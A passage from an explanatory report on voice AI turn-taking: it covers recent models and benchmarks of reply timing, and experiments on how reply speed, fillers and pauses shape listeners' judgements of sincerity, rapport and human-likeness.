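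*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports OpenAI's launch results for GPT-Live. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1, the larger version, to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons. GPT-Live-1 also scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 75.2%, compared with 0.7%. The gains on these two tests come mainly from the model in the background. The article notes that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier product and published no latency measurements.

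In September 2026 OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 available to other companies. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, with much lower latency. Developers can choose which model does the background work, including GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, and can adjust the voice's pace with written instructions. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems because it left longer gaps for them to think, which matters in a setting where users often hesitate. This is a customer's early result in a product announcement, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

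Google's current rival is Gemini 4 Live, announced on 2 December (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). In Google's own tests it starts speaking after 0.39 s, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026). It replaces Gemini 3.8 Live, which was less than three months old. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports that response times fell by a factor of more than three, so the earlier time would be about 1.2 s or more if both figures come from the same test.

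Teams measure latency in different ways, and the results can differ widely even for one product, so Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 s should not be ranked against the 0.30 s of StepFun's model. Zhang and colleagues recorded an average of 1.17 s for an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, recorded 0.31 s for the same model at its lowest reasoning setting and a median of 0.74 s at its highest.

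PersonaPlex, a model Nvidia released in January 2026 whose weights anyone can download, builds on Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai. In 2024, Moshi already replied within about 0.27 s, which is about as fast as people do, but it scored only 29.5 on VoiceBench and interrupted at nearly every pause. More recent models combine short gaps with useful answers and some ability to wait. Before OpenAI used delegation, Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, had already paired a conversational model with a background reasoner in its TML-Interaction-Small.

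### Covering the time it takes to think

Systems without such a fast conversational model can cover a delay by saying something first. The simplest method is to play a stock filler such as "I see" as soon as the user stops speaking. In a more elaborate method, the system generates a *preface*, a short opening that fits what the user has said, while it prepares the main answer.

Okafuji and colleagues' mall robot starts preparing its reply while a visitor is still speaking. A small model reads the speech recogniser's partial transcript and estimates whether the visitor's intention is clear yet. Once it is, a fast language model writes a short preface, which the robot holds until the visitor seems about to finish. A larger language model writes the main answer from the complete transcript. If the robot asks where a visitor wants to go and the visitor replies, "McDonald's would be nice," the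 robot can prepare "The burger shop, …" after hearing only the name. To limit the harm from wrong guesses, the team restricted prefaces to ten Japanese characters and barred them from stating facts or making suggestions.

The team compared three versions of the robot across 644 replies over three weekdays in January 2026. With no filler, the first sound came after 2.45 s on average. A stock filler cut this to 0.94 s and a preface to 1.15 s. The silence before the main answer was shorter after a preface (0.43 s) than after a stock filler (0.74 s).

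Neither method necessarily gets the answer to the visitor sooner. With a preface, the main answer started

1.15 + 0.43 = 1.58 s

after the visitor stopped speaking, plus however long the preface itself lasted. On these averages, any preface longer than 0.87 s would make the visitor wait longer for the answer than if the robot had stayed silent, and ten Japanese characters can easily take that long to say.

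Prefaces can also go wrong in ways that a stock filler can't. Of the 251 prefaces, 20 disrupted the conversation. Ten were fragments that broke off, and eight were vague questions. For example, when a visitor asked where the clothes shop UNIQLO was, the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" Visitors' ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions, but with only 30 questionnaires for each, the team could have missed a real difference.

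### What the benchmarks measure

Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how a system responds when the user pauses mid-turn, says something that invites a backchannel, finishes a turn, or interrupts. Its main measure is the *takeover rate*, the share of cases in which the system takes the turn. The rate should be low in the first two situations and high in the last two. The benchmark tests both kinds because a system could score perfectly on pauses by never speaking, or on finished turns by always speaking. It also records latency. Later versions add overlapping speech, longer conversations and recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves.

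A model's score can vary between papers. Chen and colleagues list PersonaPlex as starting to talk during 58% of the computer-generated pauses, while Yang and colleagues list 36% for what should be the same test. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or run it differently.

Shamsaie and Modarressi's more basic objection is that Full-Duplex-Bench treats a prompt reply to a finished turn as correct and silence as a miss, whatever the speaker wanted. Someone who says "Why do I even bother?" may not want an answer, and someone who trails off may want a moment to think. Overlap can also be welcome, as when a listener says "right" or supplies a missing word. In their view, whether silence or overlap is a failure depends on the speaker's intention.

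They built a benchmark called TACT around this idea, with 9,728 episodes taken mostly from recorded conversations. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted at each point, choosing from six intentions that include getting an immediate answer, inviting reflection, asking rhetorically and keeping the turn. For each intention, Shamsaie and Modarressi worked out how human reply times are distributed, including how often people don't reply at all. The penalty for a system's timing is

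∫ *w*(*t*) (*P*(*t*) − *S*(*t*))² d*t*.

Here *P*(*t*) is the proportion of people who would have replied by time *t*, and *S*(*t*) is 0 until the system replies and 1 afterwards. The weight *w*(*t*) makes errors count more at the times that matter most for that intention.

The penalty for silence depends on how quickly people would normally reply. When the speaker wants an immediate answer, 78% of human replies have begun within 1 second. Ignoring the weights, a system that is still silent at that moment adds (0.78 − 0)² = 0.61 to its penalty, while one that has replied adds (0.78 − 1)² = 0.05. When the speaker's question invites reflection, only 12% of people have replied after 1 second, so the silent system adds 0.01 and the quick one adds 0.77.

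Shamsaie and Modarressi tested eleven systems, not including GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live. The best, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47 out of 1, while people scored 0.86. Moshi replied within a second in at least 95% of cases, even when the speaker wanted reflection or had asked a rhetorical question. It ranked second under Full-Duplex-Bench's kind of scoring but tenth on TACT. Most systems also failed to come in early when they should have. People started 63% of invited backchannels while the other person was still talking, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex, the best system at this. The scoring method also changed the order of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's two settings. The faster setting ranked first and the slower one seventh under that older method, but the slower one ranked higher on TACT.

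The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the judgements of five raters, compared with 0.46 for the older kind of score and 0.39 for latency alone. For these systems, then, reply speed is a rather weak guide to how well people think a system times its turns. The labels are somewhat uncertain because annotators often disagreed about what a speaker wanted, and the reference timings come only from English conversations. The best system also scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, although people's own scores hardly varied between groups.

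TACT also uses the timing of human conversation as its standard, but users might want something different from a machine. For *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in the United States and Britain whether an AI should keep listening, give a backchannel or start speaking at successive points in a user's turn. Participants chose backchannels more often when the AI was tutoring, planning or interviewing, and were more willing to let it take the turn when it was negotiating, persuading or chatting. They read text rather than hearing speech, so their answers show where in a turn people would accept a reply, but not how many milliseconds the AI should wait.

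## What reply speed suggests about sincerity and rapport

Listeners use the timing of a reply to judge the speaker as well as the answer. A long delay can make someone seem to be hiding the truth, and quick exchanges can make two people seem to get along. Nearly all the evidence comes from people judging other people, usually from a recording or a short written scene.

### Slow answers seem less sincere

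Ziano and Wang (2020), in *Slow Lies*, ran fourteen experiments on reply speed and perceived sincerity with 7,565 people in the United States, Britain and France, and registered their plans for ten of them in advance. Some earlier researchers had found that slow replies seem less sincere, some the reverse, and others that a medium delay seems most sincere. Many had used small samples, or had measured reply speed alongside other features of speech instead of varying it.

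Ziano and Wang's best test of timing alone used edited sound recordings. In each one, a speaker either said that they had liked a friend's cake or denied stealing money from their employer. Ziano and Wang kept the words and the voice the same but set the silence between the question and the answer to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 seconds. Each of 1,133 people heard four recordings, all with the same delay, and rated the speakers' sincerity from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating for each delay fell below the rating for an immediate answer.

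| Delay | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in sincerity (points) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The fall in perceived sincerity at a 1-second delay was too small to distinguish from chance, although the true fall could be as large as about 0.36 points given the margin of error. Many voice systems now reply within about a second. Even if listeners judged machines as they judge people, cutting a delay from 1 second to 0.3 would probably do little for perceived sincerity, though cutting a 3-second delay could do more.

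Ziano and Wang found a larger effect with videos of a police interview, in which a suspect denied stealing money either at once or after about 5 seconds. The delay lowered sincerity ratings from 3.84 to 2.44 and raised the share of guilty verdicts from 40% to 73%. In the sound recordings, ratings fell by only 0.83 points, and delay mattered about as much for the cake as for the theft, so the accusation alone doesn't explain the larger drop in the videos. The actors may have behaved differently in the slow videos, since the paper describes inserting silence only into the sound recordings. Viewers could also watch the suspect's face during the delay.

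Most of the other experiments used written scenes. In one, Maria tells a friend that she liked a film, and readers' ratings of her sincerity fell from 5.93 to 5.10 when she waited 2 seconds to reply. That drop was twice as large as the one for the same delay in the recordings, perhaps because readers are told that Maria "waits two seconds" and can hardly miss it.

Ziano and Wang estimate from pooled data that a slow reply lowers perceived sincerity by 0.75 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.89). This is large for social psychology, where the average effect is about 0.40. But the estimate combines delays of 2 to 18 seconds and leaves out the edited sound recordings, so it is a poor guide to differences of a fraction of a second.

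### What listeners think the delay means

Ziano and Wang propose that listeners take a delay as a sign that the speaker is suppressing a truthful thought or making up an answer. In one written scene, readers' suspicion that a woman was suppressing another thought rose from 2.83 to 3.67 when she delayed her answer by 2 seconds. Statistically, that suspicion accounted for 0.37 points of the 0.85-point fall in how sincere they thought she was.

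They also tested the second half of this explanation without mentioning a delay. When the scene stated that Michelle seemed to be suppressing another thought, her sincerity rating fell from 4.97 to 3.31, and when it stated that she seemed to be improvising, the rating fell from 5.65 to 4.26. These results are not very surprising, because the added sentences nearly state that she is insincere.

Better evidence comes from situations where a speaker is less likely to be pausing to suppress an answer or invent one. The table shows average sincerity ratings from three of Ziano and Wang's experiments.

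| Situation | Delay | Immediate answer | Delayed answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best friend praises your cake | 15 s | 6.01 | 4.84 | 1.17 |
| Best friend criticises your cake | 15 s | 6.21 | 5.78 | 0.43 |
| Man denies stealing candy today | 10 s | 4.65 | 3.03 | 1.62 |
| Man denies stealing candy ten years ago | 10 s | 4.07 | 3.61 | 0.46 |
| Man denies a murder today | 10 s | 4.55 | 3.51 | 1.04 |
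| Man denies a murder ten years ago | 10 s | 4.48 | 3.65 | 0.83 |
| Suspect denies theft on video | 5 s | 4.20 | 2.58 | 1.62 |
| Same video, viewers told to ignore speed | 5 s | 4.16 | 3.18 | 0.98 |

A friend who calls the cake "really bad" has little reason to make that up, so a delayed reply does less to make them seem insincere. When a stranger gave the same criticism, the delay made no difference. Similarly, in a separate experiment, a slow denial of wrongdoing raised guilty verdicts from 42% to 83%, but a slow admission raised them only from 85% to 90%.

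Delay also matters less when the speaker might be trying to remember. Anyone might need time to recall whether they took some candy ten years ago, but not whether they killed someone. The evidence for this contrast between candy and murder is weak (p = 0.048), but the evidence that delay matters less for older events in general is stronger (p = 0.004).

The last two rows of the table show whether people can ignore reply speed when asked. The instruction reduced the effect of delay by about 40%. Without it, viewers judged 31% of the prompt suspects and 75% of the slow ones guilty. With it, the figures were 35% and 60%, according to the counts for each actor. Most of the change came from viewers judging slow speakers less harshly. One interpretation is that people penalise slowness rather than reward speed. A voice AI that answers promptly would then avoid a penalty without gaining credit,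 and telling users to ignore its speed might not lower their opinion of it.

Ziano and Wang also tested whether reply speed affects generosity by asking 275 French students how much of an imaginary €1 they would give to people suspected of a crime. The students rated suspects who replied slowly as much less sincere than those who replied promptly (2.58 versus 3.50), yet offered them almost the same amount (€0.24 versus €0.25). Ziano and Wang acknowledge that this is a weak test, because few people would want to give money to a suspect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people act differently towards someone who seems less sincere.

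A slow answer can seem more genuine. *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* reports that people judged slow responses as more authentic when the responses were about groups that society discourages people from disliking. Participants judged their own attitudes as well as other people's, and slowness increased perceived authenticity more for their own, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how listeners judge a speaker.

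Ziano and Wang used only simple questions with short answers, so they did not test whether an immediate answer to a complicated question seems insincere. A very fast voice AI would seem most at risk in that case.

### Silence after a request

Listeners judge whether someone is willing to help partly by how quickly they reply. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, edited simulated telephone calls between friends so that 0, 600 or 1,200 ms of silence came before a "yeah" or "sure". Each increase in silence made the speaker seem less willing to do what the friend had asked. The silence was a stronger cue than the pitch of the reply. A follow-up, *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (2011), found the same decline among speakers of English, Italian and Japanese, although their average ratings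 differed.

Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, found with 28 German listeners that perceived willingness fell mainly once the pause passed 600 ms. Whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise also made a difference. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence Also Speaks*, tested gaps of 200 to 950 ms in Mandarin and found that timing affected judgements of acceptances most and of noncommittal replies least. They cite later work by Roberts that places the main drop at 700 to 800 ms. Refusals become more common in real telephone calls at about the same point, so listeners may have learned the pattern from experience.

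A one-second delay could make a voice assistant's "sure" sound reluctant, while hardly changing how sincere it seems. If users judge the assistant as they would a person, faster replies would remove that false impression of reluctance.

People sometimes excuse a delay that has an innocent cause. *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution* (Matzinger, Pleyer and Żywiczyński, 2023) compared native Polish speakers with Chinese speakers of Polish as a second language, who answered after either 200 or 1,200 ms. The longer pause made native speakers seem less willing to grant a request, but it made no difference to how willing non-native speakers seemed, presumably because listeners put the delay down to the effort of using a second language.

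The same listeners did not make this allowance for knowledge questions. A long pause made both groups seem less knowledgeable and less confident, although a second language can slow any kind of answer. Matzinger suggests in the University of Vienna's *Can you make me a coffee?* that requests matter more socially because they show whether someone will cooperate. The question about the two medicines is a knowledge question, so if people treat machines the same way, users might hear a slow answer to it as uncertain even when they know the connection is poor.

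### Quick replies and rapport

In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied rapport in live conversations between 66 students, most of them strangers to one another. Each student was due to have ten conversations, but a few fell through, leaving 322. Each conversation lasted 10 minutes and could be about anything. Afterwards the students rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched a recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

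People reported more enjoyment and connection in conversations with shorter gaps. When a conversation's average gap was one standard deviation shorter, enjoyment was about 0.35 standard deviations higher and connection about 0.28 higher. The other person's gaps mattered more for connection than the student's own, with standardised coefficients of −0.22 and −0.08. A voice AI takes the other person's place in the conversation, and its developer controls how quickly it replies.

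The link was much weaker from moment to moment. When Templeton and colleagues divided each conversation into 30-second periods, the coefficient for connection was −0.03. It was −0.07 when 22 of the students returned to talk with three close friends each. The overall pace of a conversation therefore seems to be a better guide to rapport than any single quick reply.

People who already feel connected may find each other easier to predict and so reply sooner, which means these results don't show that quick replies cause rapport. To test the effect of timing itself, Templeton and colleagues took short clips from six of the conversations and changed only the gaps. The average gap was 279 ms in the original clips, 56 ms in the fast versions and 557 ms in the slow ones. The researchers asked 450 people to judge how much the speakers had enjoyed the conversation and how connected they had felt.

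Listeners rated the fast versions higher than the originals on both questions. They rated the slow versions lower for enjoyment, but not reliably lower for connection. The effect was modest. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests the gaps accounted for about 4% of the variation in enjoyment ratings and 2% in connection ratings, after allowing for differences between listeners and between clips.

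Differences of less than 300 ms thus affected judgements of rapport, whereas a one-second difference had no clear effect on judgements of sincerity. One reason may be that each clip contained about ten altered gaps, while Ziano and Wang's recordings contained one. The listeners were judging how two other people felt about each other, and a user of voice AI, who takes part in the conversation, might respond differently.

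Long silences don't always harm rapport. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examined gaps of more than 2 seconds in the same set of recordings. Strangers felt less connected as these gaps began, while friends felt more connected. Three raters who did not know which pairs were friends found the strangers' gaps more awkward. Friends laughed more often during the gaps, and strangers were more likely to change the subject afterwards. It is unclear whether someone who talks to the same assistant every day would react to its silences as they would to a stranger's or a friend's.

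### Speed as an honest signal

An *honest signal* is one that is hard to produce without the quality it indicates. Templeton and colleagues argue that quick replies are an honest signal of connection because people cannot consciously control responses faster than 250 ms. To reply that fast, a person must follow the other speaker closely enough to predict where the turn is going. "We don't think they are something that can be faked," Templeton told PsyPost (*How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal*, 2022).

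There is some evidence that fast replies reflect good listening. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people whom observers rated as better listeners also replied faster. But a person's general pace is weaker evidence than the speed of a single reply, because someone who cannot time one reply to the millisecond can still decide to pay closer attention or to jump in sooner. Quick agreement such as "yeah" also takes little understanding, and Templeton and colleagues accept that fast replies in an argument may mean that neither person is listening.

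*Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reports that most of the evidence in one meta-analysis pointed to slower answers from liars, but some studies found no difference or faster answers. One proposed explanation for the faster answers is that liars speed up because they believe it makes them more credible. Reply speed is probably a useful but imperfect signal between people.

### What happens to the signal in a machine

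The argument for honesty depends on a limit of the human body, and a voice AI doesn't have that limit. The developer can change most of what determines its latency. The effect on what a listener should conclude follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after a fast reply = odds before × P(fast | understood) / P(fast | not understood).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts with even odds that the other party has understood. If people reply within 250 ms in 60% of cases when they have understood and in 30% when they have not, a fast reply raises the odds to 2 to 1. If a machine replies that fast 90% of the time whether or not it has understood, a fast reply leaves the odds even.

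Reply speed does reveal a little about real systems. A quick reply that doesn't cut off the user suggests that the system detects the ends of turns well, and some models take longer when the developer allows them more reasoning. Neither shows that the system serves the user's interests. A language model that produces words at a steady rate also takes no longer to produce a false sentence than a true one of the same length, so the usual reason for suspecting a slow speaker, that lying takes longer, doesn't apply.

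Listeners may respond to reply speed even when it doesn't reflect how well the speakers understand each other. Templeton and colleagues' altered clips are good evidence for this, because listeners heard more rapport when audio editing alone had shortened the gaps. A developer who shortens a voice AI's gaps makes the same kind of change, though users usually know they are talking to a machine.

Users who know they are talking to a machine might discount its speed. Ziano and Wang's listeners were more forgiving when a delay had an innocent explanation, and Matzinger and colleagues' listeners allowed for a foreign accent when judging requests. But telling listeners to ignore speed still left about 60% of its effect on sincerity, and a known cause for the delay made no difference for knowledge questions. Users therefore seem more likely to discount speed partly than completely. They might also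 interpret a machine's delay differently, for example as a sign of heavy processing, and that could affect whether they believe its answers.

No published experiment seems to have varied a robot's or voice agent's reply delay and asked people how sincere or honest it was. The nearest studies measured other things. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, 25 of 54 participants gave fast responses as the main reason for choosing their favourite agent, although nobody had told them that speed would vary. This shows that people notice and dislike a machine's delays, but they can dislike waiting without doubting the machine's honesty.

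*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) varied how long a small robot took to answer and measured trust and reliance. Its face-to-face experiment had only 19 participants, and the robot announced each wait in advance, so participants had less reason to wonder what a silence meant.

People seem willing to rate a robot's sincerity. *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal* (2012) reports that a robot seemed more sincere when its gestures matched its speech. An experimenter could collect the same kind of rating for edited recordings like Ziano and Wang's, with added delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds, the range in which most voice systems now operate.

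## Whether human-like timing makes a machine seem human

The first step from timing to influence is that human-like timing makes a machine seem more like a person. What counts as human-like depends on the medium. People usually reply within a fraction of a second in spoken conversation, but even a quick reply in a text chat usually takes several seconds because they have to read the message and type an answer. A 2-second delay is therefore slow for a voice assistant but very fast for someone typing, so experiments on text chatbots could easily produce the opposite results from experiments on speech.

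Some researchers ask people how human-like a system seemed. Others ask about *social presence*, the feeling of being in contact with someone, which a user can have while knowing that the other party is a machine.

### Reply speed in spoken conversation

Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should a Communication Robot Respond?*, tested how long a talking robot should take to answer. People most preferred a delay of 1 second, about five times the most common gap between turns in human conversation. The researchers compared delays in steps of 1 second, so people might have liked 0.5 or 1.5 seconds just as much or more. The preference also doesn't show that the delay made the robot seem more human, since people may like a short pause because it gives them time to get ready to listen.

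Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, collected ratings of human-likeness after live spoken conversations. They asked 39 people to talk for 7 minutes to each of two versions of Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. The conversations were about ethical dilemmas, which tend to make people pause and think.

The basic version waited for about a second of silence before preparing its reply. The improved version used two models trained on conversations between people. One estimated from the words whether a turn was complete, and the other predicted from the sound who would be speaking over the next 2 seconds. The improved version also started preparing replies before the user had finished, so it could sometimes answer after about 0.6 seconds.

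The improved version had a median response latency of 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the basic one. Participants marked 6.9% of the improved version's turns as interruptions, compared with 16.6% for the basic version. They rated the improved version as more human-like and more fluent, and 27 of the 39 preferred it.

This is good evidence that turn-taking as a whole affects how human a robot seems, but weaker evidence about latency. Participants did not rate the basic version as significantly slower, although its median latency was almost twice as long. Skantze and Irfan suggest that, because the robot was leading the conversation, people found it natural for it to take time before its next question. The interruptions are a likelier explanation for the ratings because participants noticed them, though a gap can affect people who don't consciously notice it.

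The two versions also differed in ways unrelated to when they spoke. The researchers told participants that they could talk to the improved robot "as if you would talk to a human" and interrupt it whenever they liked. The basic robot ignored interruptions and showed a red light when it wasn't listening. Both the mention of a human and the red light could have led participants to rate the improved robot as more human-like than the basic one.

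### Pauses in text chatbots

In text conversations, several experiments have found that slower replies seem more human. *Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) compared a customer-service chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delays depended on the complexity of the user's message and of the reply. People found the slower chatbot more human, felt more social presence and were more satisfied with the conversation. The airline Lufthansa had already slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained about its instant replies.

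Other researchers found the reverse, that users thought delayed chatbots were less likeable or had less attractive personalities. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, suspected that differences in users' experience explained the disagreement. They asked 202 students to choose a mobile phone plan with a chatbot's help, and told all of them that it was a chatbot. It replied to some students within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and to the rest after 2.3 seconds on average. The table shows average ratings of social presence on a scale from 1 to 7.

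| Students | Instant reply | Delayed reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 | +0.68 |
| Had used a chatbot | 4.25 | 3.74 | −0.51 |
| Everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 | +0.05 |

The delay made the chatbot seem more human to new users and less human to experienced ones. These effects almost cancelled out, so averaging across all users would have shown no effect of timing.

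Gnewuch and colleagues explain this with *expectancy violations theory*, which holds that people notice unexpected behaviour and try to make sense of it. New users had only chatted with people, so an instant reply made them notice that they were dealing with a machine. Experienced users were used to instant replies, so the delay seemed odd. In both cases, on this explanation, thinking about the timing interrupted the automatic social response that the computers-are-social-actors account describes.

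The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence for why. The researchers could randomize the delays but not the students' experience, so the experienced students may also have differed in other ways, such as their interest in technology. The size of the negative effect among experienced users is also uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.02 to −0.01).

If expectations do drive the effect, it can change as technology changes. The team submitted this study in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, when most chatbots followed scripts and answered at once. Far fewer people would count as new users now, and many are used to chatbots that take several seconds to answer a hard question. Expectations of voice systems could change too. Someone who talks every day to a system that answers in 0.3 seconds may come to find a 2-second pause strange.

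Human timing also varies with what the other person has just said. Jiang and colleagues studied pauses in ten videos of counselling conversations, then built a text chatbot that used similar ones. It answered a direct request for advice with no added pause, waited 2 to 3 seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark, and could wait up to 16 seconds after someone described something very painful. Two of the researchers later checked the conversations and agreed with the chatbot's choice of strategy 86% of the time.

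Half of the 50 participants used this chatbot, and the other half used one that always replied as soon as it could. Everyone discussed a career problem and a relationship problem. The chatbot with fitted pauses scored higher for human-likeness in both conversations, with effect sizes of *r* = 0.36 for careers and 0.30 for relationships. The published test statistics imply that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the pausing chatbot would give the higher rating about 71% of the time for careers and 67% for relationships, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

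The slower chatbot often seemed more human. One participant compared its silences to "a sigh or a small breath", but others took them as a fault, and one wondered whether the system was malfunctioning. Any machine that pauses for effect risks the same reaction, because users know that computers can be slow for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

The two chatbots differed in more than their pauses. The one that paused was also told to acknowledge feelings, and it guided users through deep breaths when they expressed intense distress. While it waited, the screen could show "Assistant is reflecting quietly", whereas the other showed only "Thinking…" or "Answering…". Jiang and colleagues compared the meaning of the two chatbots' replies by computer and found no significant difference, but this kind of comparison mostly measures what a reply is about and could miss a warmer tone. The words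 and the status messages may well account for some of the effect.

These text experiments fit the idea that a machine seems more human when it responds at the pace of a person using the same medium. In speech, that would mean gaps much shorter than 1 second. The robot experiment by Shiwa and colleagues does not fit this idea very well, but it measured preference, and people may not want a robot to answer as quickly as a friend would.

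### Fillers and backchannels

*Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, a research review by Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2023), describes how much listeners infer from fillers. After an "um", listeners expect the speaker to mention something new, but not after a cough or sniffle of the same length. They also use fillers to judge how certain a speaker is. If someone asks to borrow a book and hears "um… all right", they may suspect that the owner would rather keep it.

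These inferences make sense because people tend to say "um" when they have trouble planning what to say. A machine can say it before a sentence that is already complete, as Google's Duplex system did when it called businesses to make bookings. This might make the machine seem more human, but it might also make it seem unsure or incompetent.

Earlier experiments on conversational fillers had mixed results. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* summarises research in which simple fillers such as "uh" could make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable. Longer ones, such as "let me think" with a thoughtful gesture, covered the delay without this effect. *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction* reports that fillers made a robot seem more human, more alive and more likeable to children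 aged nine and ten, without making it seem less intelligent or trustworthy. The robot also made gestures, which may partly explain the results.

A filler has to come at the right moment. In recorded conversations between people and a robot, Lala, Nakamura and Kawahara (2019) found that the average delay before a filler depends on which filler it is (*Analysis of Effect and Timing of Fillers in Natural Turn-Taking*). They conclude that a system can use fillers to take its turn sooner without sounding less natural.

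Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested hesitation more directly in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*. People played an online game with a speech agent, in which each took turns describing objects on a grid for the other to find. The agent's voice was synthetic, based on a man's spontaneous Irish English. For some players the agent spoke fluently, and for the others it began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Before and after the game, 56 players rated the agent on Doyle and colleagues' Partner Modelling Questionnaire, which scores competence and human-likeness separately.

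The hesitations made no significant difference to how human-like the agent seemed. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, players' opinion of the fluent agent's competence fell during the game, while their opinion of the hesitant agent's competence stayed about the same. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which each player could see some objects that the other could not, so a partner who never hesitated may have seemed out of touch with the task.

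In this experiment, fillers affected a judgement close to trust without any detectable change in how human the agent seemed. That casts doubt on the assumption that fillers affect trust by making a machine seem human. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate difference in human-likeness. The agent's lines were also recorded in advance, so it could not react to what the player said, and players may have found it mechanical whether or not it said "um".

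In live conversation, fillers seem to help mainly by making a wait feel shorter. In *Mitigating Response Delays*, 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, which replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character stayed silent, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture while saying something like "Hmm, let's see…". At the two longer delays, people rated the characters that said "Hmm" as quicker to reply than the silent ones, although both took equally long to answer. Ratings of engagement, competence and overall impression did not differ significantly between these two groups of characters at those delays.

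The researchers asked people which kind of wait they would want in future systems, but not how human the characters seemed. Thirty-five people put the human-style filler first, 12 the loading icon and 7 silence. Most evidently didn't mind a machine using a human habit, though about a fifth preferred a signal that no person could give.

Backchannels, sounds such as "hmm" and "yeah", may affect users differently. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which these sounds from a voice agent made users feel more heard, but a user could feel heard without thinking that the agent is human.

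Skantze and Irfan left backchannels such as "mhmm" out of their robot because they had no quick way to produce ones that suited the moment and matched its voice. Their improved robot seemed more human even without them. GPT-Live can produce backchannels, but the experiments described here do not show whether this makes it seem more human to users.

### A Turing test for speech

In a Turing test, judges try to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one run on speech-to-speech systems. The researchers recorded 28 people in a studio talking to nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They often gave the systems a human role, such as the speaker's mother or a friend back from holiday, to stop them from revealing what they were. The recordings then went into an online game along with conversations between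 people. By September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the speakers was human.

None of the nine systems came close to passing. Players judged them to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

These results are weak evidence about the importance of timing, because the researchers removed many of the timing differences between humans and machines. They adjusted the recordings so that the gaps between speakers were similar, partly to remove network delays. They also left out many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, since most of the systems could not yet interrupt as people do. Both decisions made the comparison fairer in other respects, but they meant that a slow reply could not identify a machine and that the human conversations had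 fewer interruptions than usual.

The test suggests that ordinary gaps are not enough to make a machine pass as human, since judges recognised most of the machines even without unusual silences. The researchers also had text-to-speech programs read out scripted conversations, with gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns. These were judged to be human more often than most of the nine systems were, but less often than real people were. Some of the scripts came from real conversations, so the wording may have helped as much as the timing.

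To find out what had revealed the systems as machines, Li and colleagues had people score the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human scores for logic, memory and pronunciation. They did worse on emotional expression, rhythm, intonation and stress, and they rarely used fillers or made breathing sounds. Some of these weaknesses involve timing, because rhythm depends partly on where a speaker pauses within a turn, but adjusting the gaps between turns would not have corrected them.

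Players with the most AI experience gave the right answer 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those with the least. As with the text chatbots, the same system can make a different impression on people who have encountered similar ones. Systems may therefore have to keep improving to seem as human as they did before.

The judges listened to recordings lasting about 20 to 60 seconds and could not test a speaker by interrupting or falling silent. The systems also predate GPT-Live, whose main advances are in overlap, backchannels and waiting, all of which the editing reduced. The low pass rates may therefore not apply to the newest full-duplex models, and a test of those models would have to leave their timing intact.

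### Timing compared with voice
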